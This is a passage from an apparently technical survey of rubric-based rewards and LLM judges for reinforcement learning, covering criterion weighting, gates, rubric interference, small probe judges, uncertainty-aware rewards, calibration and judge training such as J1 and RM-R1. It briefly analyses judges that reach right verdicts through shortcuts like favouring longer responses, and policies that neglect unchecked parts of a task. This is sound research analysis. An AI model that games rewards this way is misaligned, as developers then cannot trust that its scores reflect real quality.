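A developer who wants to keep the explicit rule can add a gate, which sets the score to zero if the response fails any essential criterion. In the warfarin rubric, the two criteria with a weight of 1.0 are essential. With the gate, note A scores 0 and note B keeps its 0.73. RLR3, which combines judges with program checks, uses a similar gate.

The gate's drawback is that wrongly failing a response on one essential criterion reduces its whole score to zero. Without the gate, wrongly failing a perfect note on the first criterion would lower its score by only 1.0/3.7 = 0.27. Such mistakes can be frequent. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade college chemistry answers, it matched the human graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions about single criteria, or 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. If a judge had an independent 22% chance of wrongly failing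 each essential criterion that a note met, a note that met both would keep its score only 0.78² = 61% of the time. At a 5% error rate, it would keep its score 90% of the time.

A gate can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If none of the sampled notes names a painkiller, they all score 0, and their differences on the other four criteria are lost. A gate also makes any mistake in the rubric more harmful. With the bicarbonate rubric described earlier, a gate would give no credit to a response with another defensible starting dose.

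A milder fix is to raise the weight of the criterion that matters most. If naming a painkiller has a weight of 3.0, note A scores 2.7/5.7 = 0.47 and note B scores 4.7/5.7 = 0.82. A wrong verdict on that criterion then changes the score by 0.53, which is large but doesn't determine the whole score.

### Where the weights come from

Many methods give every criterion the same weight. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan et al., 2026) shows how this can go wrong with a question about the capital of France. One response correctly says Paris. The other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing, and it scores higher because those two minor criteria together count for more than the essential one. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, since a response can earn credit several times for the same thing.

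Asking a language model to write down a weight for each criterion barely helps. Yang and colleagues tried this on six sets of preference pairs, keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed, and accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.8 percentage points compared with equal weights. Their own method, importance-aware criteria weighting (ICW), asks an easier question many times:

1. For every pair of criteria, a model says which one matters more for this prompt. It answers twice, with the two criteria in either order.
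2. If both answers favor criterion i over criterion j, the method records that i should have α times the weight of j, where α is a fixed number such as 3. If the answers conflict or the model sees no difference, it records a ratio of 1.
3. These ratios form a square matrix. The weights are its principal eigenvector, which roughly means the set of weights whose ratios best fit all the recorded ones together.
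4. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the model sees its earlier answers and reasons and compares every pair again. The method keeps the new matrix only if it is more consistent.

If α = 3 and the model ranks naming a painkiller above the word limit and the word limit above plain language, the weights are 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. Even these comparisons aren't fully consistent, because the first two rankings imply that naming a painkiller should have 3 × 3 = 9 times the weight of plain language, while comparing them directly gives 3. If the model instead ranked plain language above naming a painkiller, the comparisons would form a circle and all three weights would be equal. Step 4 is meant to catch such circles.

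ICW raised accuracy over equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 points and by 2.6 on average. The headline figure of 5.79% is a relative gain, from 0.720 to 0.762. Gunjal and colleagues' importance labels, which need much less computation, gained 1.5 points on average. A weighting rule from RRD, which gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts are correlated, gained 1.7. ICW's lead over these two methods may be slightly overstated, because Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. However, on the four benchmarks where they varied α, every value they tried from 2 upwards gave higher average accuracy than the RRD rule.

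The weights also affected training. Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights and to 23.5% with ICW.

This method needs K(K − 1) comparisons for K criteria, which is 20 for the warfarin rubric and 380 for a rubric of 20 criteria. Each round of revision needs the same number again. The developer does this work once per prompt, however many responses the judge grades. Making all the comparisons in one call lost most of the benefit, and on JudgeBench it did slightly worse than equal weights (75.8% against 76.2%).

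### One criterion at a time or all at once

Autorubric calls the judge separately for each criterion so that one verdict doesn't affect the next. Each call has to include the whole response, so grading five criteria means processing it five times. This takes a lot of compute when the response is long, as agents' outputs often are. Grading all the criteria in one call takes less compute, but the verdicts may depend on each other.

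*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures this dependence, which it calls rubric interference. The researchers kept the response fixed and changed the rubric around a criterion in four ways:

- **Expansion:** they compared the verdict on the criterion alone with its verdict in the full list.
- **Subsetting:** they compared a short list with a longer one that contained it.
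- **Reordering:** they shuffled the list.
- **Noise:** they added criteria from unrelated conversations.

Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of the physicians' criteria from HealthBench whether it graded each criterion alone or in the full list. Every verdict stayed the same for only 36% of responses, which is about what one would expect if 11% of verdicts change and most responses have close to ten criteria. Most total scores could therefore change. Chance explains few of the changed verdicts, because at least 98% of verdicts matched when the researchers repeated an identical grading with a new random seed.

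On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions where each criterion gets 0 to 4 points, the gap between grading criteria separately and grading them together grew with the number of criteria. For Qwen3-32B, the average difference was 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. In one published example with three criteria and a five-point scale, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 for comprehension and 3 for factuality when it graded each alone, but 4 and 2 when it graded them together. These differences cancel in an unweighted sum, but they wouldn't if the two criteria had different weights.

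The proposed remedy, self-anchored rubric alignment (SARA), trains the judge without human labels to grade a full list of criteria as it would grade each criterion alone. The judge writes an analysis of every criterion in one pass. A slowly updated copy of the judge is then given one criterion at a time and assigns probabilities to the words of the analysis for that criterion. Training moves the judge's probabilities towards the copy's. A second loss term keeps the verdict lines and the format stable, and the training data include shuffled lists and unrelated criteria.

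On ResearchQA, the share of responses with fully matching verdicts rose from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B. The gains on HealthBench were smaller, and Qwen3-32B didn't improve there. The trained judges write longer analyses (611 tokens instead of 405 for Qwen3-8B on HealthBench), which offsets some of the savings.

A bigger doubt is whether the verdict on a criterion alone is the right target. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of HealthBench criteria when it graded the full list, but on only 72.9% when it graded each alone. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, while the two larger Qwen models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they graded one criterion at a time. After training with SARA, Qwen3-8B's agreement on full lists fell to 73.1%, so it had become more consistent but, by this measure, less accurate. GPT-4.1 makes mistakes too, but a weak judge may well benefit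 from seeing related criteria together. For strong judges, separate calls still look like the safer choice where the budget allows them.

### How small a judge can be

Using a smaller model as the judge also makes separate calls more practical. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. They extracted each verdict in three ways. The first was to have the model write its verdict, and the second was to compare the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The third was to use a probe, a small linear classifier that reads the model's internal state after the last word of the prompt and predicts whether the response meets the criterion. Only the probe needs training, and the language model doesn't change.

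The table shows the results on science questions with instance-specific rubrics. The measure is macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally, so a judge can't do well by marking everything as met. A perfect judge would score 1.

| Judge | Written verdict | Yes/No probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

So the small model's internal state contains most of the information needed for a verdict, even though its written verdicts are poor. On responses from two unfamiliar model families, the 1.7B probe fell to 0.741, compared with 0.394 for the written verdicts.

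Xie and colleagues then fitted a 1.7B probe to 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts, which cost about $2.43, and used it as the reward for training a 4B policy. The policy's rubric score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 when the reward came from the 8B model's written verdicts. Judging with the 8B model took 10.7 times as long (25.0 hours against 2.3), but the whole training run took only 1.26 times as long.

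The comparison of scores isn't quite fair, because GPT-4o also graded the final policies and the probe, unlike the 8B judge, had learned to imitate GPT-4o. In a blind check, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 prompts. This shows that the training helped, but not that the probe is a better judge than the 8B model.

Larger probes produced worse policies. The 8B probe matched GPT-4o's verdicts best, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many responses nearly the same extreme score, which leaves GRPO few differences to learn from. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test therefore does not reliably predict how useful it will be in training.

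### Using the judge's uncertainty

The methods so far treat uncertain and confident verdicts alike. The simplest way to allow for doubt is to collect several verdicts on each criterion and take the majority. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this on 80 chatbot conversations with six criteria each. Gemini 3 Flash chose the reference label 60.4% of the time, and taking three or five votes raised that by at most 1.1 points. For GPT-5.4-nano, voting lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 4.1 points. A panel of Gemini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.1 8B got 57.1%, worse than Gemini alone, probably because the two weaker judges (51.0% and 19.4%) could outvote it. Each setup was run only once, so the small differences may be noise, but these results don't suggest that voting is worth several times as many model calls.

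Voting hides how much the judges disagreed. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RaRE that uses this disagreement. Two judges each read the response and the whole rubric and give a rating from 1 to 5. RaRE uses the probability that each judge assigns to every rating.

First, RaRE gives more weight to the more confident judge. Suppose judge 1 assigns 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a rating of 5, while judge 2 splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. Their expected ratings are 4.1 and 3.0, with variances of 0.09 and 1. RaRE weights each judge by 1/(1 + variance), which gives 0.92 and 0.50, so the combined rating is 3.71 instead of the plain average of 3.55.

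Second, RaRE ignores responses on which the judges strongly disagree. It divides the gap between the ratings by 4, the largest possible gap, and compares the result with a threshold, which was 0.30 in the medical experiments. If the result is above the threshold, RaRE replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the remaining responses to the same prompt. This makes the response's advantage zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. Here the result is 1.1/4 = 0.275, so the response is kept.

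Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts and scored it on the English part of HealthBench:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Best of five single judges (GPT-4o mini) | 0.339 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, plain average | 0.307 |
| The same pair, dropping disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
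| The same pair, weighted and dropping disagreements | 0.364 |

Neither averaging nor confidence weighting alone beat the best single judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that isn't significant over five training runs.

The medical gain also calls for caution, because Liu and colleagues chose the threshold on prompts from HealthBench itself. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the score was 0.314 with no dropping, 0.330 at a threshold of 0.30, and 0.273 at 0.35. The last setting drops only 2% of responses, so it is hard to see why it would score four points lower than no dropping. More likely, scores vary by several points from one training run to the next, in which case the advantage of 0.025 over the best single judge could be partly luck.

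Dropping disagreements can also remove the most important warnings. Suppose a warfarin note tells the patient to stop taking the drug. One judge detects this and rates the note 1, while the other misses it and rates the note 5. RaRE drops the note, so the policy gets no penalty for the dangerous advice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In medical settings, it might be better to send such cases to a human or use the lower rating.

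The explicit formula can also use probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts. Suppose a note tells the patient to avoid "anti-inflammatory tablets", and the judge gives a 60% chance that this counts as naming ibuprofen. If the note meets the other four criteria, it scores (2.7 + 0.6)/3.7 = 0.89. With a gate, its expected score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60, so doubt about an essential criterion lowers the score instead of reducing it to zero. But this works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the criteria given a probability of 0.6 are actually met.

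Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested calibrated probabilities as a reward, though for one question ("is the final answer correct?") and not for a rubric. Their judge, which their company FuturixAI built, has about 26 billion parameters and returns a probability without writing any text. They ask the question with the two options in either order and average the results, then adjust the average p with a formula fitted to labeled examples:

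reward = σ(1.036 × log(p/(1 − p)) − 0.556)

A raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. They also use a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward stay small. The three essays from the first section, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, would get advantages of +0.07, −0.03 and −0.03 instead of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71.

Training on maths problems with this reward raised a 1.7-billion-parameter policy's score on MATH500, a standard maths test, from 72.2% to 76.8%. Using an answer key as the reward gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. An ordinary judge built on the same base model gave 75.5%, which is not significantly lower than the calibrated judge's 76.8%. The average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of correct answers was 0.141 for the ordinary judge and 0.074 for the calibrated one. The calibrated judge's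 probabilities were therefore much more accurate, but the benefit to the policy remains unproven, especially since each reward had only one training run.

The calibration also failed on problems that the policy usually got wrong, where the average reward was 0.28 but only 17% of answers were correct. It carried over poorly to code too, where the average gap was 0.142 until Agnihotri and Kapoor refitted the formula on 100 labeled code answers, which cut it to 0.090. This is a problem for instance-specific rubrics. The fit for the training runs used 1,024 labeled responses to maths problems, and for every response the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. A rubric written for one prompt contains questions that may never come up again, so a developer would have to fit one formula to many different criteria and hope that it holds for new ones.

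## Training judges on comparisons with a known answer

A developer can also train the judge itself. Weights, gates and calibration change how the developer uses the judge's verdicts, but they can't make up for a judge that often picks the wrong response. Since 2025, the usual training method has been reinforcement learning on pairs of responses where the better one is already known.

Notes A and B from the warfarin example got the same rubric score, but a pharmacist might label B as better because it names the painkillers. The judge reads the prompt and both notes, writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the pharmacist's label and 0 if it doesn't.

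If six of eight judgments of this pair pick B, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO then gives each judgment that picks B an advantage of +0.58 and each one that picks A an advantage of −1.73. Every word in a judgment, including the reasoning, gets the same advantage. If sound reasoning leads to the right verdict more often than unsound reasoning, training should strengthen it without anyone having to grade it.

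### Where the labels come from

The most reliable labels come from checking the responses. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a training method from Meta, used 5,000 maths problems with known answers and labelled a response as the worse one if its final answer was wrong. *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge of computer programs and used unit tests to see which programs worked. Anyone who repeats these checks gets the same result, but the labels can still be wrong, since unit tests can miss a bug and a maths solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step.

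Ordinary chat prompts have no known answer to check responses against, so J1 deliberately produces worse responses. For each of 17,000 prompts from real users, a language model wrote a "noisy" variant of the instruction and then answered the variant. For the warfarin prompt, the variant might ask which painkillers to avoid before surgery. Even a well-written answer to the variant can miss the point of the original prompt, so the label marking it as worse is probably right. But a judge trained on such pairs mainly learns to notice responses to a slightly different question, which may not help it choose between two responses that both answer the right question.

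Most other chat data rely on human preferences, which are a weaker standard than a test result because a label records what one person or a few people preferred, and others may disagree. If 20% of the labels went against what most people would choose, a judge that always agreed with most people would earn an average reward of only 0.8, and training would push it away from the better verdict on one pair in five. It could earn more only by learning the annotators' quirks.

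### J1 and the order of the responses

Rewarding a judge for the right verdict does little by itself to reduce order bias. If the better response comes first in 50 of 100 pairs, a judge that always picks the first response gets 50 pairs right. If the judge instead sees every pair in both orders and gets a reward only when both verdicts are right, it gets no reward, because it is wrong in one order of every pair. A judge that picks at random each time would get the reward on 25 pairs on average.

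Most biased judges are less extreme. A judge might recognize the better response in 60 of 100 pairs and pick whichever response comes first in the other 40. It would score 80% when each order is scored separately, but under the stricter rule it would score 60%, the share of pairs it can judge.

Whitehouse and colleagues tried several remedies on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The table shows the results on about 12,700 pairs in which one response is objectively correct.

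| Judge (8B) | Right in one fixed order | Right in both orders | Verdict changes with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Trained on one random order per pair | 58.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Trained on both orders | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Trained on both orders, reward only if both verdicts are right | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

The stricter reward made the judge more consistent but no better at recognizing the correct response, since its accuracy in a single order fell slightly. If that accuracy stays about the same while the judge is right in both orders more often, the judge must also be wrong in both orders more often. The main J1 models train on both orders but don't use the stricter reward, and even the 70B version changed its verdict between orders on 21.9% of pairs.

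The alternative is a pointwise judge, which reads one response at a time, so their order can't bias it. J1 trains one from the same pairs. The judge scores each response from 0 to 10 and earns a reward of 1 if the better response gets the higher score. This 8B judge was right on 53.8% of pairs and gave equal scores on 9.4%. Whitehouse and colleagues count this as a clear win over the pairwise judge's 43.9%. But breaking ties at random would raise the pointwise judge's accuracy to about 58.5%, the same as the pairwise judge's in a single order. The pointwise judge therefore seems more consistent, but no better at telling which response is better.

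Order bias may also matter less now than when J1 came out, since the five judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested showed hardly any.

J1 improved the 70B model mostly on questions with a right answer. The model's accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9% on the objectively labeled pairs, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs with human preference labels, even though more than three quarters of the training pairs came from chat. Part of this difference may come from disagreement between people, and part from the artificial way J1 produces its worse chat responses.

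J1's other experiments varied the reward. When a wrong verdict earned −1 instead of 0, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on a test of detailed instructions but rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the penalty slightly hurts. In standard GRPO the penalty should make no difference, since rescaling the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. The differences more likely reflect variation between training runs. The instruction test has only 205 pairs, so 6.3 points is 13 pairs.

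### RM-R1 and its two kinds of task

J1 does not prescribe how the judge reasons, whereas *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets a procedure that depends on the task. The judge first labels the prompt as Reasoning or Chat. Reasoning covers maths, code and anything that needs specialist knowledge or several steps of deduction. Chat covers open-ended and factual conversation, rewriting for style, and safety questions.

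For a Reasoning prompt, the judge solves the problem itself and compares both responses with its solution. For a Chat prompt, it writes a weighted rubric for that prompt, explains the weights and compares the responses on each criterion, quoting or summarizing them as evidence. In both cases it ends with a verdict, and the reward is +1 if the verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. There is no separate reward for the rubric or the solution. Rubric-ARM rewards its generator in a similar way, but here the same model writes and applies the rubric, and it reads both responses before writing it.

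The split makes sense where correctness matters more than everything else. The main criterion in a rubric for a maths problem would be "gets the right answer", which doesn't help a judge that doesn't know the answer. Solving the problem first gives the judge something to compare with. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem, because a judge with a wrong solution may reject a correct response that disagrees with it.

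The two categories are also hard to tell apart. Factual conversation counts as Chat and specialist knowledge as Reasoning, so the warfarin prompt could be either. If the judge calls it Chat, it may give accuracy a high weight without working out which painkillers are dangerous.

RM-R1 trains in two stages. It first imitates about 8,700 judgments by o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had to explain why the labeled response was better. It then trains with GRPO on preference pairs, including maths and code pairs. Chen and colleagues added the parts one at a time to Qwen 2.5 32B and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a test of about 3,000 preference pairs.

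| Version | Chat | Reasoning | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95.8% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| + rubrics or own solutions | 93.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| + sorting prompts into Chat and Reasoning | 92.3% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| + imitation stage (full RM-R1) | 95.3% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, though Chen and colleagues write that it is insufficient alone. The other three steps add 0.6 or 0.7 points each, small enough to be chance on a test of this size. Sorting the prompts did help on Reasoning, as one would expect, but part of that gain disappeared after the imitation stage. No trained version matched the untrained model on easy chat prompts.

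A separate comparison by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence that written reasoning matters. They trained the same model on about 9,000 pairs, once with the full judgments and once with only the correct verdicts. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 79.2% with full judgments and 76.6% with verdicts alone.

### Other judges with the same reward

DeepSeek's Self-Principled Critique Tuning trains a judge, DeepSeek-GRM, to write rubric-like principles for each prompt, then critique and score each response. The judge is rewarded when it gives the highest score to the response labeled best. Its training used far more data than J1's, with about 1.27 million examples for imitation and then 237,000 for reinforcement learning. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the reinforcement learning stage raised accuracy from 84.5% to 86.0% on RewardBench and from 67.0% to 69.0% on RMB, another benchmark.

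DeepSeek-GRM's principles differ from one run to the next, so it can also judge a pair 32 times and combine the scores, using a second model to filter out poor judgments. On PPE, the benchmark that contains J1's objectively labeled pairs, this raised accuracy from 62.2% to 65.2%. J1-70B scored 69.6%. Whitehouse and colleagues take its lead as a sign that their training pairs are better, but much of it may come from starting with a larger model. The 70B Llama model already scored 65.8% before J1's training, and J1-8B scored only 59.8%.

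JudgeLRM also trains models with 3 to 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning with a reward for the verdict. In Chen and colleagues' tests it averaged 64.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 69.2% and 73.9% for the two 7B versions of RM-R1. CompassJudger-2 uses the known answer mainly as a filter. The model writes several judgments of the same item, and training keeps those that reach the right verdict. Neither the filter nor the reward screens out judgments that reach the right verdict for bad reasons.

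### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

One of RM-R1's published judgments shows the problem. The user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 labels the prompt as Chat and writes a rubric with 40% for accuracy, 30% for comprehensiveness, 20% for clarity and 10% for helpfulness. It then picks the labeled winner, response B, partly on the grounds that "vision loss", which response A lists, is not typical of the disease. But eye damage is a well-known complication. Chen and colleagues present this judgment as a faithful, content-based application of the rubric. In training, it would have earned the full reward, which would have made everything in its text slightly more likely, including the mistake about vision loss.

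Such cases must be common, because a judge with two options is often right by luck. If a judge finds the decisive difference in half of all pairs and guesses on the rest, it is right 75% of the time, and a third of its right verdicts are guesses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning on a standard set of maths problems, which have far too many possible answers for a model to guess the right one. On preference pairs, the models often chose the right response but gave a flawed critique, while a wrong verdict almost always came with a wrong critique.

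For the preference pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro measured each critique's similarity to a human-written one, so a critique could count as "flawed" for giving a valid reason that the human didn't mention.

A judge can also be right more often than chance by following a shortcut. Suppose the preferred response is the longer one in 60% of the training pairs. A judge that always picks the longer response earns an average reward of 0.6. J1's stricter rule doesn't lower that average, because the judge picks the same response in either order.

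*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) measures the problem by rationale consistency, or how well a judge's reasons match those that humans gave. Training on verdicts alone lowered consistency. A reward that combined the right verdict with matching reasons raised it from 25% to 37%. That is still low, but as with the critiques, a judge may have good reasons that no annotator wrote down. Rationale consistency also separated the strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, from the rest, which accuracy no longer did.

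### Learning from written reasons

Another remedy is to train the judge on the annotators' reasons instead of scoring them. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, argue that a verdict depends on which criteria the judge chooses and how carefully it applies them. In maths the main criterion is obvious, so a reward for the verdict mostly improves how carefully the judge applies it. In chat the choice of criteria can decide the verdict, but the reward gives every word the same credit, whether or not it names a criterion.

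Their training data come from HelpSteer3, a set of human preference labels, each with a reason of one or two sentences. As in SARA, the judge writes a judgment, and training moves its next-word probabilities at every position towards those of the teacher, a slowly updated copy of the judge. Here, though, the teacher has also read the human's reason, which the judge never sees.

The teacher can correct the exact word where the judge names the wrong criterion, which a single reward cannot do. In a sample of 102 judgments, the passages that named and defined criteria made up 16.7% of the text but accounted for 44.4% of the total difference between judge and teacher.

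Hong and colleagues then remove part of this signal. Let H be the entropy of a model's prediction, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next words. At each position they compute:

ΔH = H(judge) − H(teacher)

A large positive ΔH means the human's reason made the teacher more certain. In one example, the human had called a response "difficult to read", and the teacher put nearly all its probability on "Readability" as the next criterion. A large negative ΔH means the reason made the teacher less certain. For a story-writing prompt, the judge gave "Originality" a probability of 83%, but the human had stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher spread its probability over words such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity". Hong and colleagues suspect that copying a very certain teacher leads the judge to memorize particular words, while copying an uncertain one keeps several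 suitable criteria open. So they drop the 70% of positions with the highest ΔH and train on the rest.

They compared this with the ordinary reward for the verdict, using Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. All the judges below started from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last column averages the overall scores on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which are harder successors to the older tests.

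| Training | Chat (RM-Bench) | Factuality (RewardBench 2) | Maths (RewardBench 2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the verdict | 74.1% | 71.8% | 87.4% | 80.3% |
| Human reasons, all positions | 76.7% | 78.5% | 81.4% | 80.2% |
| Human reasons, selected positions | 80.5% | 79.2% | 84.2% | 82.5% |

The results fit the argument about criteria. Learning from reasons helped on chat and factuality but hurt on one of the two maths tests. With all positions included, the gains and losses cancelled out. The obvious next step would be to train a judge using the reward for maths and code and the reasons for chat, but the experiments don't include one.

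The explanation about memorizing is less certain than the benefit of dropping positions. On the 30B model, keeping the positions with the highest ΔH instead gave an average of 79.2%, worse than using all positions. But on a 4B model, the same choice gave 78.4%, better than using all positions (77.7%) and close to the proposed method (79.0%).

Hong and colleagues also replaced the human reasons with instance-specific rubrics written by Claude Opus 4.8, which were almost eight times as long. The 4B judge averaged 77.7% with the rubrics and 79.0% with the human reasons, and nearly all of the difference was on RewardBench 2. The rubrics may have worked less well because they also list criteria that didn't affect the comparison, while a short reason contains only what decided it. This result doesn't show that giving a judge a rubric when it grades is unhelpful, because here the rubrics were used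 only to teach the judge.

The method needs annotators' reasons, and it can't help if those reasons are generic. HelpSteer3 also needed cleaning. Hong and colleagues found that about 918 of some 1,553 usable validation items were exact copies of training items, so a judge trained on the original data could score well on that validation set by memorizing the copied items.

These results also show that the earlier judges are outdated. When Hong and colleagues ran a 32B version of RM-R1 on the same tests, it scored 84.1% on RM-Bench but only 69.6% on RewardBench 2, where their own 30B judge scored 77.2%. Claude Sonnet 4, a general model from 2025 with no special training as a judge, scored 81.5%. The main reasons to train a small judge are therefore its lower cost and the ability to run it without depending on another company's model.

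### Responses from newer models

A trained judge learns from older models' responses, but developers mostly want to grade new models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how much this matters. They sorted nine open models into a weak group, such as Gemma 2 9B, and a strong group, such as Llama 3.3 70B. For maths problems with known answers, they paired a right and a wrong response from the same model. Then they trained three judges in three ways on the weak group's responses.

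All nine judges trained on weak responses were less accurate on the strong group's responses than on the weak group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The mismatch between training and test responses seems to be the main cause, rather than strong models' mistakes being harder to spot, because eight of the nine judges trained on strong responses did better on strong responses than on weak ones. Training on strong responses instead of weak ones raised accuracy on strong responses in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, usually with little loss of accuracy on weak ones.

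Continuing to train the old judge on new responses worked nearly as well as retraining from scratch for two of the three models that Singh and colleagues tried. New questions were a bigger problem than new models. Judges did up to 10.2 points worse on questions that weren't in their training data than on new responses to familiar questions, and 17 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop. A developer who knows which prompts a judge will grade could therefore gain a lot by including them in its training.

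These judges learned by imitating a teacher's judgments or from pairs of good and bad judgments. None was trained with reinforcement learning, so the size of the drop may differ for judges that were, such as J1. The "strong" models are now old, and nobody knows whether the gap between them and the models of late 2026 would cause a larger drop.

JURIST is an attempt to deal with this for code. Its judge has only 1.7 billion parameters and picks the best of several programs by comparing them in pairs and counting votes. Unit tests supply the labels in training, but the judge doesn't see them when it is in use. There are plenty of older training problems with programs by weaker models, and only a few recent problems with programs by stronger ones. Qin and colleagues use the small recent set to decide how much each kind of older data should count:

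1. The judge takes one training step on the older data, with a weight for each of six groups (two websites at three levels of difficulty).
2. The method measures the judge's loss on the recent set.
3. It raises the weight of a group if learning from that group lowers this loss, and reduces the weight if it doesn't.

With GRPO, the change in a weight is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) times a measure of how well the two sets of data agree, where p is the probability that the judge picks a working program. The square root is 0.5 when p is 0.5, 0.14 when p is 0.98, and 0 when the judge is always right. Easy old problems therefore lose influence as the judge gets better at them.

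In the test, each judge had to choose among four programs that DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale wrote for each of 131 newer problems. The figures are averages over repeated runs of each judge.

| Training of the judge | All problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 62.0% |
| Older data | 83.4% | 69.0% |
| Recent data | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Both together | 82.8% | 67.7% |
| Older data, weighted with the help of the recent data | 84.7% | 71.6% |

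Even unweighted training on weaker models' programs helped the judge choose among a stronger model's programs. The weighting added 1.4 points overall and 2.6 on hard problems. Qin and colleagues report that both gains are statistically significant, but they repeated only the judging, not the training, so chance variation between training runs could have produced them.

The most striking claim is that JURIST matches Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard problems, at 73.8%, for $0.23 instead of $106.48. JURIST does cost far less, but the test is poor at separating good judges. All four programs work on 63.4% of the problems and none works on another 13%, so the judge's choice matters on about 31 problems. JURIST chose a working program on about 28 of those and Claude on about 30.

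The test also covers only new problems, because all four models whose programs Qin and colleagues used for testing appear in the training or recent data. One of them, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, wrote some of the programs in the recent set, so the weighting had already adjusted the judge to that model's code.

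## Using program checks only where they apply

Even a well-trained judge can be bad at counting. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a college recommendation and wants the letter p to appear at least 15 times in the answer. One response has 16 p's and the other has 13, which one line of Python counts correctly every time. Rubric-ARM's trained judge had the requirement in its rubric, but it chose the response with 13 in all six trials, once explaining that only this response had enough p's.

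A program can't check whether the advice about colleges is good, though, so the developer has to divide the grading between programs and a judge. The developer can divide it by task, by instruction or by criterion.

### Sorting whole tasks

The simplest method is to use a program check for training prompts with a known answer, and a reward model or a judge with a rubric for the rest. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) does this on a small scale with Qwen3-4B-Base, using verifiers for maths problems and questions from the web, and a reward model for chat. When a run trains on several kinds of task in turn, the type of reward changes at each stage. Two other runs used the same 5,000 maths prompts in the same order. The run with the verifier took 2.6 hours and the one with the reward model took 3.0, so program checks may be slightly faster, though a difference in response length could explain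 the gap.

Checkable tasks go beyond maths and code. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the technical report for a large open model, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), as an example of work that extends verifiable rewards to visual tasks such as reading text in an image, counting objects and locating them.

The two kinds of reward don't need a common scale under GRPO, because it never compares a maths answer's reward of 1 with the 0.73 a judge gave an essay.

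The trouble is that many tasks are only partly checkable. The warfarin prompt has no single right answer, so this method would send it to the judge, which would then have to count the words as well. A prompt that asks for the solution to an equation and an explanation for a ten-year-old would go to the answer key, and the policy could learn to neglect the explanation. (RM-R1's split into Reasoning and Chat has the same weakness.)

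One way to handle a task with both a known answer and other qualities is to blend two rewards. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, do this for questions about images:

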